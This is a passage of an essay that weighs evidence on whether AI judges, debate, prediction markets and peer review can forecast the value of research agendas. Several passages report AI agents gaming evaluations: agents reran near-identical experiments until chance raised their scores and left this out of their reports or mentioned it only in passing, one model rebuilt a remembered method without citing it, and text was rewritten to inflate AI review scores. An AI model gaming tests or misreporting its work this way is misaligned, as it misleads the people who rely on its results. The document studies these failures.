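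Citation counts also reflect popularity. A convenient tool for agenda A, the work on cheating in programming tests, could gather hundreds of citations while a correct theorem for agenda B gathered ten. A perfect forecaster of citations would then choose A, even if B did more for safety. Tong and colleagues used their judge to train a second model that proposes research. That model writes several ideas, the judge compares them in pairs, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If the judge has learned to favour fashionable topics, training will push the proposals towards them.

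Gong and colleagues reduced social-science papers to a research question and a theoretical framing, and asked models which of four prestige tiers each paper's journal belonged to. The test used neither citations nor results. Small models trained on past examples chose the right tier for 55 to 86 percent of papers, depending on the field, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On the same test in management, journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36 percent individually and scored 42 percent by majority vote, while the best trained model scored 59 percent.

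The result of this comparison is less surprising given that the models had seen 4,479 labelled examples in exactly this format and the editors had not. The type of question also matters, since models without this training did poorly at assigning tiers but much better at choosing the stronger of two proposals.

| Evaluator, management papers | Choosing among four tiers | Choosing between two proposals |
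|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 before training | about 25% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 after training | 55% | 84% |
| Majority of editors | 42% | not tested |

Much of what the models learned may therefore be where to draw the lines between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, put 87 percent of the papers in one tier. A director choosing between two agendas doesn't need those lines, and an ordinary model did nearly as well as the trained one for that purpose.

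Some of the trained models also seem to have relied on the proposals' wording. When Gong and colleagues shortened the proposals to brief statements of the idea, GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55 to 49 percent, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 58 to 33 percent.

The trained models were more accurate when they were more confident, and across the eight fields they were right about 95 percent of the time on the tenth of papers where their confidence was highest. A director could choose to use only such a model's most confident predictions, but these would be predictions of a journal's prestige, not of the research's value.

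Explicit reasoning didn't help on this test. A management model that learned to reason before answering scored 40 percent, compared with 59 percent for the best model that learned to answer directly. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that such judgement is hard to break into steps. But the result comes from one training setup, and Mule and colleagues' best reasoning model did slightly better than their direct one on new data. The result therefore only weakly supports the worry that a debate leaves out whatever people can't put into words.

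### What a field will study next

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' research ideas with later publications. Its benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, gives a model the papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics up to a certain date and asks for five research ideas. An AI judge then looks for matching papers from roughly the next four months. At least one of GPT-4.1's ideas matched a paper in 49 percent of 624 trials when the model read recent abstracts, and in 76 percent when it read a summary of them.

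Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, reached 95 percent by the same method, but its forecasts were vaguer. A judge that couldn't see the outcomes gave them an average generality score of 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 12, against 3.6 for GPT-4.1's. Across all the rated forecasts, the most general matched later papers about twice as often as the most specific. Qwen2.5 kept most of its lead under a stricter matching rule, so Li and colleagues can't say how much of the lead comes from vagueness. In a debate, an opponent could at least demand to know what would count against a forecast.

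Four months is also very short for research, so many of the matching papers must have been under way before the model made its forecast. The model may have been detecting current work more than predicting new directions.

An accurate forecast that others will study an idea can be a reason not to fund it. If other laboratories will soon do the work in agenda A anyway, funding it adds little, and the money may do more good in B. Such forecasts are useful to a director mainly for estimating what would happen without the funding. A model that simply recommended the ideas others were most likely to study would favor the work that least needs the director's money.

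### Good proposals that become ordinary research

All tests that rely on ratings of proposals, including TASTE, assume that a good proposal tends to become good research. Si and colleagues tested this assumption. In their first study, expert researchers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, without knowing who had written them. Kanke reports that the AI ideas lost their advantage when researchers then carried out ideas from that study.

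Like those first raters, debaters and judges work from a written proposal. If an idea's flaws appear only when somebody builds it, a well-written proposal for a flawed idea can win a debate. An opponent may predict some of the flaws, such as a baseline that will be hard to beat, and a debate could then do better than a rater working alone. Researchers could test this by holding debates over the ideas in Si's study and checking whether the verdicts match the ratings given before the ideas were carried out or those given after.

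AI judges may need to hear an opposing argument more than human judges do. Kanke also cites *SoundnessBench* (2026), which found that language models lean strongly towards approval when judging whether proposals are sound.

AI agents also did poorly on two longer projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. These reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and they had answered the same questions in their own way. However, a later run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

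The agents started with ideas similar to those the authors had tried, but went wrong by dropping promising ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Criticism helped the agents surprisingly little. AI reviewers rejected most of the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, including that one agent had hand-picked its examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think the criticism helped so little partly because the serious objections were mixed in with many minor ones. A debate might do better, since an opponent limited to a few hundred words has to lead with its most damaging point. But the objection would still need to reach someone with the authority to stop the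 project.

A test by the research group Epoch AI shows why a judge would also need the raw records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents had 3,000 processor-hours to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both had repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Sol's report didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Debaters arguing over which method to fund would have started from inflated figures, and only an opponent with access to the logs could have corrected them.

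These results may already understate what agents can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Remembered results and missing failures

A model can appear to predict a result that it has already read. Suppose it recognises 30 percent of the pairs of ideas in a test, remembers which idea won, and guesses the rest. It scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 percent without predicting anything. Removing names and numbers from the descriptions helps only if the model can't recognise the idea itself.

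Epoch AI saw something similar when it gave its task to GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the known method, and didn't mention where the method came from.

The studies differ in how well they avoid testing models on results they were trained on. Mule and colleagues drew their main test from the same years as their training data, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been trained on the later papers. Gong and colleagues used only articles published after June 2025, which is safer, although developers don't disclose everything their models were trained on. Kanke's design is the safest, because the agents made their forecasts before anyone had run the experiments.

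Running every proposal also avoids a second problem, which is that most records cover only finished, published work. Both methods in each of Mule and colleagues' pairs had reached a leaderboard, and even the lowest tier in Gong and colleagues' test consisted of published articles. A model trained on such records learns to tell good work from better work. A director must also judge proposals that would produce nothing, and the model has seen few projects like that. But running every proposal is affordable only when experiments are inexpensive, as in Kanke's study, where proposing and running five cost about $15 to $24.

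### From experiments to agendas

Most of this evidence concerns which experiment to run next. It applies fairly directly to agenda A, whose team could use a model like Mule and colleagues' to shortlist methods for reducing cheating, then test the best few and find out within days if the model was wrong.

There is much less evidence on choosing a research agenda. Gong and colleagues come closest, because their models judged a research question before seeing any results, but the models predicted only where the paper would be published. Li and colleagues' forecasts help with the narrower question of what other people will do. Neither study covers whether a theory like B's will hold for much stronger models. Kanke notes that METR found no evidence early in 2026 that any of four leading developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions, so laboratories seem to have been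 cautious so far.

A laboratory probably makes too few large funding decisions to train a forecasting model on its own past choices. Gong and colleagues needed between about 2,100 and 5,600 examples for each field, and a laboratory that makes ten such decisions a year would take more than 200 years to collect the smaller number. The examples would also go out of date. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 47 percent on recent ones, compared with 58 percent for the same model trained on newer papers, partly because journals had raised their standards. Examples would probably go out of date faster in alignment research, where the systems under study change every few months.

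## Surveys and markets that forecast which findings replicate

The best record of how well people forecast research results comes from replication, in which a second team repeats a published study with new data to see whether the finding holds up. The result is usually known within a year or two, and large projects have produced dozens of results at a time. Researchers have also compared the forecasts people made alone with those they made after trading or discussion, which comes close to testing whether argument improves judgements about research.

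### How a replication market works

In a replication market, researchers trade shares in a finding before they know the result of the repeat study. Each share pays one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't, and the organisers later exchange tokens for money. Someone who thinks the finding has a 70 percent chance of replicating should buy while a share costs less than 0.70 tokens. The price is therefore roughly the group's estimate of that chance.

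In the main studies, a computer program took the other side of every trade and raised the price as people bought. Under its rule, moving the price from p₀ to p₁ costs a buyer

b × ln((1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁))

tokens, where b controls how much money it takes to move the price. Suppose b is 10 and the price is 0.50. A trader who believes in the 70 percent chance buys until the price reaches 0.70, which costs 5.1 tokens and brings 8.5 shares. The trader gains 3.4 tokens if the finding replicates and loses 5.1 if it doesn't, an average gain of about 0.8 if 70 percent is right. Any further share would cost more than 0.70, so the trader stops there.

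Traders don't have to give reasons, so a researcher can bet on a hunch that no debater could put into words.

### Trading compared with a survey

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the four main studies. Dreber and colleagues (2015) and Forsell and colleagues (2019) ran markets on psychology findings, Camerer and colleagues (2016) on economics experiments, and Camerer and colleagues (2018) on social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The traders first answered a survey about each finding. The table counts a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50 percent.

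| Study | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues (2015) | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% |
| Camerer and colleagues (2016) | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% |
| Camerer and colleagues (2018) | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% |
| Forsell and colleagues (2019) | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% | 66% |

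The forecasts clearly contained information, but their 73 percent accuracy should be compared with the 60 percent that someone would have achieved by knowing only each project's replication rate and giving the same answer for every finding in it. In the economics study, the market was no more accurate than answering "yes" for every finding.

Prices were also too high on average, and low prices were more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 findings with a final price below 0.50, 28 failed to replicate. Of the 72 at or above 0.50, 47 replicated, though Gordon and colleagues note that some of the repeat studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. A funder could therefore treat a low price as a serious warning and a high price as mild reassurance.

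Trading added little to the forecasts the same people had already given privately. The seven-point difference in accuracy between the market and the survey could be due to chance. Market prices had a lower average error than the survey, 0.38 compared with 0.42, but this was partly because they were more extreme. When Gordon and colleagues instead used the share of survey answers that favoured replication, the survey's average error fell to 0.39.

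Replication can also be predicted from p-values alone, which takes even less work. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, and a lower one is usually stronger evidence of an effect. Findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated 74 percent of the time, and the others did 28 percent of the time. Those rates imply that a rule based on this cutoff alone would have been right about 73 percent of the time, as often as the market. The market's prices still correlated more strongly with the outcomes than the rule did (0.58 compared with 0.46).

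*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for 29 findings from the pandemic. The market's opening prices, which were based on p-values, were right for 76 percent of the findings. After trading, the prices were right for 69 percent, or two fewer findings.

Forecasters seem to do worse when they have no earlier result to examine. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* covers 22 tests of whether established social-science theories applied in a new context. According to Marcoci and colleagues, markets and surveys were each right only half the time. With so few tests, the forecasters' real accuracy could be as high as 70 percent. The result still matters because this task is closer to that of a research director, who has to forecast studies that nobody has run.

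### Whether discussion improved the forecasts

A project called repliCATS had people argue before they settled on a forecast. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, describe its version of the IDEA method:

1. Each member of a small group reads the paper and privately estimates the chance that the finding will replicate.
2. The members see one another's anonymous estimates and reasons, and discuss them.
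3. Each member privately gives a second estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the group never has to agree.

In a 2019 trial, five groups of five people assessed the same 25 findings. Their combined forecasts were right 84 percent of the time. Fraser and colleagues advise caution because most participants were psychologists judging psychology papers, and some may have known the results, which were already public.

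*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compared the estimates in that trial before and after discussion, which typically lasted about 15 minutes per finding. Of 625 estimates, 254 moved closer to the outcome, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same. The average Brier score fell by 0.03, a modest improvement given that participants' scores before discussion ranged from 0.13 to 0.25.

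Some of that improvement could occur without anyone learning anything about the findings. Suppose two people give a finding a 90 and a 50 percent chance of replicating, and it replicates. Their average Brier score is 0.13. If both move to 70 percent, it drops to 0.09, although their average forecast hasn't changed. But when people only converge on their average, the moves away from the truth add up to as much as the moves towards it. In the trial, the helpful moves averaged 13 percentage points and the harmful ones 11, and there were twice as many helpful ones, so the average forecast moved about 3 points in the right direction.

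So the second round added some information, but the trial can't show that it came from the arguments. Participants also saw each other's numbers, and someone who remembered a result might have influenced the others, although the organisers asked such people to stay out of the discussion.

Marcoci and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using findings that nobody had yet tried to replicate. After discussion, the accuracy of groups with more research experience fell from 69 to 64 percent, while that of groups of beginners rose from 59 to 66 percent. The average distance between forecasts and outcomes hardly changed for either kind of group. Individually, beginners improved more than experienced participants, so discussion may mainly help people who start out knowing less. If so, debate would be more useful to a non-expert judge than to a director who already knows the field.

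These discussions were cooperative, and nobody had to defend an assigned side. Researchers could test AI debate in a similar way. Before the repeat studies came out, forecasters would estimate the chance that each finding replicates. Some would then read an AI debate about the finding, some would see only other people's estimates, and some would think again on their own. By the statistical standards used earlier for supervisors, telling 70 percent accuracy from 80 percent would take about 290 findings per group, or fewer if every group judged the same findings. That is a lot of replications, but they would be far easier to collect than 290 completed research agendas.

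### SCORE and the machine forecasts

In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called SCORE to test whether people or machines could assess the credibility of social-science findings on a large scale. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, April 2026) announced the main results. Of the 164 papers that the programme's researchers tried to replicate, 49 percent replicated by the usual criterion.

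In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (2026), Mody and colleagues compared the programme's two methods for collecting human forecasts, using 37 replications. Markets and paid surveys were right 73 percent of the time, and repliCATS discussion groups were right 68 percent of the time. Both methods gave a replicable finding a higher forecast than a non-replicable one in about 76 percent of possible pairs. With so few replications, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the comparison can't show whether trading or discussion works better.

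The announcement's higher figures of 76 and 78 percent come from the best-performing way of scoring each method. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset alone includes 38 ways of combining a group's estimates, and the best of 38 will score well partly by luck. A laboratory that tried many ways of combining debate verdicts and reported the best would have the same problem.

The programme's machine forecasts were worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems, one of them a market of trading programs, that failed to distinguish replicable findings from the rest. The systems used methods such as hand-chosen features of papers and graphs of related facts, so their failure is weak evidence about current language models.

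The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares the three rounds of a later contest, which was open to any automated method, including language models. In the first round, none of the 10 teams beat 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50 percent. In the second, all 15 did. Of the fifth of claims they rated most likely to replicate, 78 percent did, compared with 33 percent of the fifth they rated least likely. Only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25 in the third round, which had 41 claims and moved to research on health behaviour. These figures use each team's best set of predictions, which makes the teams look somewhat better than they would in real use.

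*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the typical entry in the second round was right 63 percent of the time. That is below the human figures from SCORE, but the people and the machines judged different sets of claims. The drop in the third round suggests that a method tuned on one field may need new examples for another. Alignment research has no comparable collection of replications to learn from.

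Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained trading programs on 402 past replications and then had them trade alongside people in markets on 30 new ones. These mixed markets did at least as well as the programs alone except in marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so the exceptions may be due to chance.

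### Will it hold up, and will it matter?

Markets need a question that somebody can settle objectively at a set time. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* points out that most scientific hypotheses don't meet this requirement, because researchers usually accept or reject them gradually. Even whether a finding replicates can depend on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied thirteen definitions to SCORE's replications and got success rates from 29 to 75 percent. The organisers of a replication market can fix one definition in advance. For agenda B, they would have to say what counts as a theory "holding" for models that don't exist yet, and traders might wait years for their money.

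A finding can also replicate and still be worthless. Fraser and colleagues give the example of a badly designed study whose two measures are linked by construction, so repeating it exactly will always produce the same result. Agenda A could have this problem if models recognise its tests. Another team using the same tests would find the same drop in cheating, so a replication market would correctly give the finding a high price.

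Forecasters may also confuse whether a finding will replicate with whether it is important. Fraser and colleagues worried that people's opinions about a study's importance would bias their replication forecasts, so they asked about importance separately. A debate judge could make the opposite mistake by treating a research agenda as important because a debater proved that its results are solid.

Experts are probably better at predicting whether a finding will replicate than at judging how important it will be. Much of the evidence about replication, such as the p-value and sample size, is in the paper, whereas a finding's importance depends on what other people discover and do later. Forecasters can also check their judgement against hundreds of past replications, but nobody has a similar record of how valuable research agendas turned out to be. In TASTE, researchers who judged proposals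 alone agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance.

A market could instead pay out on an official verdict about quality. *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* (Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) studied markets on the UK's national assessment of university research. But such a market has the same weakness as a self-resolving one, because traders earn money by predicting other people's opinions, even when those opinions are mistaken.

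*Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* describes a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson that funders use markets to encourage research on the questions they care about, without picking the research groups. The funder would still have to choose the questions. For the director choosing between A and B, forecasts are more useful for checking the published results that each debater relies on. If the case for B depends on three findings, and outside researchers in a quick survey give one of them a 30 percent chance of replicating, the director can ask B's debater whether the case holds without it.

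## How well peer reviewers predict the impact of research

Even if all the findings behind a proposal are correct, someone has to judge whether it deserves funding. Funders, journals and conferences mostly rely on peer review to decide what to fund or publish. Researchers in the same field read a proposal or paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and score it. Like the judge in a debate, they work mainly from written arguments, and decades of their scores can be compared with one another and with later results.

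### Would another committee decide the same way?

In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26 percent). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23 percent). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35 percent. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

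Measured against chance, the 2021 committees were about as consistent at rejecting papers as at accepting them. The second committee confirmed 85 percent of rejections, a higher rate than for acceptances, but the committees turned down so many papers that random decisions would have confirmed 77 percent. They agreed least about the best work. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, with only three papers on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

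Grant reviewers have done even worse in at least one test. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and didn't agree at all, in either their scores or their written critiques. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites several other studies in which two reviewers' scores had a correlation of about 0.2, while *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement on European Union grants.

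The 25 applications were unusual because the NIH had funded all of them, some after a revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why this matters. They measure agreement as

variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance among reviewers of the same proposal).

Across 2,076 NIH applications of all quality levels, inter-rater reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. It fell to zero when Erosheva and colleagues kept only about the best-scoring two-thirds. Part of that fall is an artefact, since they used the same scores to select the applications and to measure agreement about them. But reliability should still be lower among proposals of similar quality, because the proposals vary less while reviewers disagree as much as ever.

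Choosing reviewers more carefully may not reduce disagreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, testing reviewers' experience and expertise along with other factors. Most of the factors linked to disagreement had small effects.

### How NIH scores can predict results and still be poor guides

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both judged papers by the number of references. A better test compares reviewers' scores with the research's later impact, usually measured by citations, an imperfect proxy.

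Li and Agha (2015) made the largest such comparison, using more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants from the same field and year and adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, funding and institutions. Grants with scores about ten percentile points worse produced, on average, 7 percent fewer publications and 15 percent fewer citations. Reviewers had therefore noticed something in the proposals that helped predict impact and wasn't evident from the applicants' CVs.

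Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20 percentiles, the range in which the NIH usually has to choose. Within that range, the score explained only about 1 percent of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54 percent of the time. Only grants in the top two percentiles clearly stood out, and even among grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

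Both analyses can be right, partly because they address different questions. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, so a 15 percent difference is about 44 citations, which is small next to the standard deviation of 574. A difference of that size is clear in an average over 130,000 grants but almost impossible to see when choosing between two. A slight edge in prediction therefore benefits the NIH, which makes thousands of choices, but a laboratory that picks one agenda a year may never notice it.

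### What funded projects hide

The other part of the explanation is restriction of range, which makes a real relationship look weaker when the data cover only a narrow band of cases. Suppose reviewers score ten proposals from 1 to 10, and the value of the research, in the same order, would turn out to be

10, 30, 20, 40, 30, 60, 50, 80, 60, 80.

The scores predict value very well, with a correlation of 0.91. But if the funder supports only the top three proposals, an evaluator sees only their values, which are 80, 60 and 80, and the correlation among those three is zero. The evaluator would conclude that the reviewers had no skill, even though the projects they picked were worth 73 on average and the ones they rejected were worth 34.

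Real reviewers are much less accurate than that. If scores and value have a correlation of 0.5 across all proposals and both follow a normal distribution, the correlation within the top tenth is only 0.23. The same reviewers would pick the better of two random proposals 67 percent of the time, but the better of two from the top tenth only about 57 percent of the time, because those proposals are closer together.

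Restriction of range only partly explains why NIH scores predict citations so weakly. The 1 percent of variance that Fang and colleagues found corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. The usual correction raises this to roughly 0.19 across all applications, which is still weak. That figure is rough because the correction assumes normal distributions and citation counts have a long tail.

Li and Agha's data were also restricted, since they included only funded grants. About 1 percent of these had scores worse than the 50th percentile, and among them worse scores went with more citations. Officials had presumably made exceptions for proposals in which they saw special promise, so these projects may not be representative of the low-scoring proposals that went unfunded.

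### Following the rejected papers

Papers are easier to study than grants because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and compared their citations with those of the 414 accepted papers. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) made a similar comparison for accepted papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference.

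| Work compared | Correlation between better review scores and citations |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected papers | 0.22 |
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted papers | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted papers | 0.09–0.10 |
| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted papers | 0.15 |
| NIH grants in the top 20 percentiles | 0.09 |

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, but this may be an oversimplification. If scores and citations were related in the same way at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among accepted ones, because accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores. The 2014 figure is only about two standard errors below that, and the ICLR figure matches it. Li and Agha found that NIH scores were most informative among the best-scoring grants. Reviewers may therefore be no worse at judging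 strong work, but their scores are still a weak guide for a funder choosing among strong proposals.

The most famous example of missed successes comes from medical journals. Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading journals, which published 62 of them. Other journals published 757 of the rest, including the 14 most cited papers in the whole set. The three journals accepted so few manuscripts that picking at random would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that the journals had little ability to spot the biggest successes than that they were biased against them. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014) replied on behalf of the *BMJ*, one of the three, that a rejection by an editor isn't peer review and that journals don't select for citations alone.

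The evidence that peer review screens for impact is stronger when researchers look at averages. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts later received about 40 percent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

One recent result is harder to explain by restriction of range. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared about 22,000 accepted and rejected ICLR submissions on a citation-based measure of disruptiveness, meaning how far a paper redirects later research. Review scores were essentially unrelated to disruptiveness, and accepted papers were no more disruptive than rejected ones. Either reviewers can't recognise this quality in advance, or the measure doesn't capture it well.

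### AI reviewers and later citations

AI reviewers might predict impact better if developers trained them on outcomes instead of human opinions. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to give higher ratings to papers that later gathered more citations. In a test on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with citations.

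The main comparison with human reviewers is less convincing. It covers only the 1,000 most cited of those papers, a group that nobody could have picked out in advance. The model's correlation on this group was 0.78 and the human reviewers' was 0.49. The average human rating was 5.3 for the hundred most cited papers and 5.1 for the hundred least cited, a gap that looks too small for a correlation of 0.49.

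A fairer test used 218 papers that first appeared after the base model's training data ended. The model scored 0.65 and the human reviewers 0.39, though these papers had at most about 18 months to gather citations. The model was also given only the start of each paper and was trained on raw citation counts, so it may partly be recognising popular topics. Rasool and colleagues recommend the model only as an optional flag for editors. It could still help a funder that wanted a second look at rejected proposals, if it worked on proposals as well as on finished papers.

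Ordinary AI reviewers seem to share opinions that people don't hold. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI scores predicted a conference's decisions less well than human scores did, which is unsurprising because the people who made those decisions could see the human reviews. It is more worrying that a language model can raise a paper's AI scores by rewriting the text without improving the science. A laboratory that used several AI judges for its debates could therefore get a confident majority for the better-written case.

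### What discussion adds

Many peer reviewers discuss their scores, and the results are not encouraging. Defenders of debate can still object that peer review is a poor imitation of it, since a reviewer may spend a few hours on a paper and nobody has the job of arguing against it.

Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, compare several panels that discussed the same grant applications. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, agreement within panels was 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, which is no better than chance. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before authors responded and reviewers conferred, and 0.586 afterwards.

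*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) examines how reviewers come to agree. At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during rebuttal and discussion. Reviewers raised 30 percent of their ratings and lowered 1.5 percent, and those who had scored a paper well below their colleagues were especially likely to raise their scores. When the paper simulated reviewers who changed their scores in a similar pattern without learning anything new, the correlation still rose to 0.26, but the share of chosen papers that belonged in the top 32 percent fell from 61 to 58 percent.

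In that simulation, a paper "belonged" if it would rank highly over many independent reviews, which doesn't necessarily make it valuable. Real rebuttals may also have corrected mistakes. Still, a laboratory shouldn't treat judges' agreement after a debate as evidence that the debate worked.

One advantage of debate is that an opponent rewarded for winning wouldn't give way as the low-scoring reviewers did. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the 2021 committees had disagreed. Some reported that one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. A good opponent should find many of these problems. But 48 percent of the answers described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement between the committees, and in such cases an opponent has nothing decisive to find.

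More reviewing time would also help only partly. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that raising the number of reviews per paper at ICLR 2027 from about three to about four would take some fifty more working years and raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5 to 60.8 percent. That estimate is for adding reviewers, but giving each reviewer longer to read may not settle disagreements either. In 2021, co-authors who had spent months with their papers disagreed roughly a third of the time on which of their joint submissions was better.

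Close knowledge of a piece of research seems to help people predict its impact. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports an experiment at a large AI conference in which authors ranked their own submissions. Their rankings predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did, and the papers they ranked highest received more than twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest. If a debate could get some of that knowledge to the judge, it might well predict impact better than ordinary review. However, these authors were comparing their own finished papers, and a team asked to rank its agenda against a rival's would have an incentive to favor its own.

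### Screening agendas and choosing between them

A laboratory could reasonably use debates to cut a list of twenty agendas to five. Proposals on a long list differ a lot, an opponent can often point out a fatal flaw, and even moderately accurate judges improve the average quality of the agendas that remain. The laboratory would still lose some good agendas, so it might keep a few that the judges disagree on.

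Agendas A and B would probably both survive that cut. The director would then have to choose between two strong proposals, and a judge as good as the reviewers in the earlier example would be right about 57 percent of the time. Debate might improve on this, but the record of peer review contains no evidence that it would make such a close choice safe. The best chance is that one of the two turns out to be weak when checked against hidden tests or some other verifiable fact, since screening out a weak proposal is easier than choosing between strong ones.

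## Whether evaluation by argument favours short-term, easily explained research

A judge can check more facts about a research agenda that produces measurable results within weeks than about a slower one. If judges reward whatever debaters can support during the debate, the faster agenda has an advantage unrelated to its value. Other legible research, meaning work whose value an outsider can quickly understand and check, has the same advantage.

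The advantage could grow over time:

1. The judge gives more credit to claims that come with checkable evidence.
2. Quick, measurable projects offer more such claims, so they win more close debates.
3. People and AI systems that write proposals notice what wins and propose more projects of that kind. If the laboratory also trains debaters on the verdicts, they learn to rely on arguments that suit such projects.

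Evaluation by argument can favour short-term research even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose a laboratory receives equal numbers of measurable and long-horizon proposals, and their true values follow the same normal distribution. The judge's estimates capture 80 percent of the variation in value among the measurable proposals but only 20 percent among the long-horizon ones. The judge rates a proposal close to average when it knows little about it, so the estimates for long-horizon proposals bunch together near the average. If the laboratory funds every proposal the judge rates at least one standard deviation of true value above average, it funds 13 percent of the measurable proposals and 1.3 percent of the long-horizon ones. Measurable proposals then make up 91 percent of the funded proposals.

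The funded proposals in this example are worth, on average, what the judge estimated, so the judge has done nothing wrong. But the laboratory misses nearly all of the best long-horizon work.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model how people respond when only part of their work earns a reward. They use the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics worry that teachers would then neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

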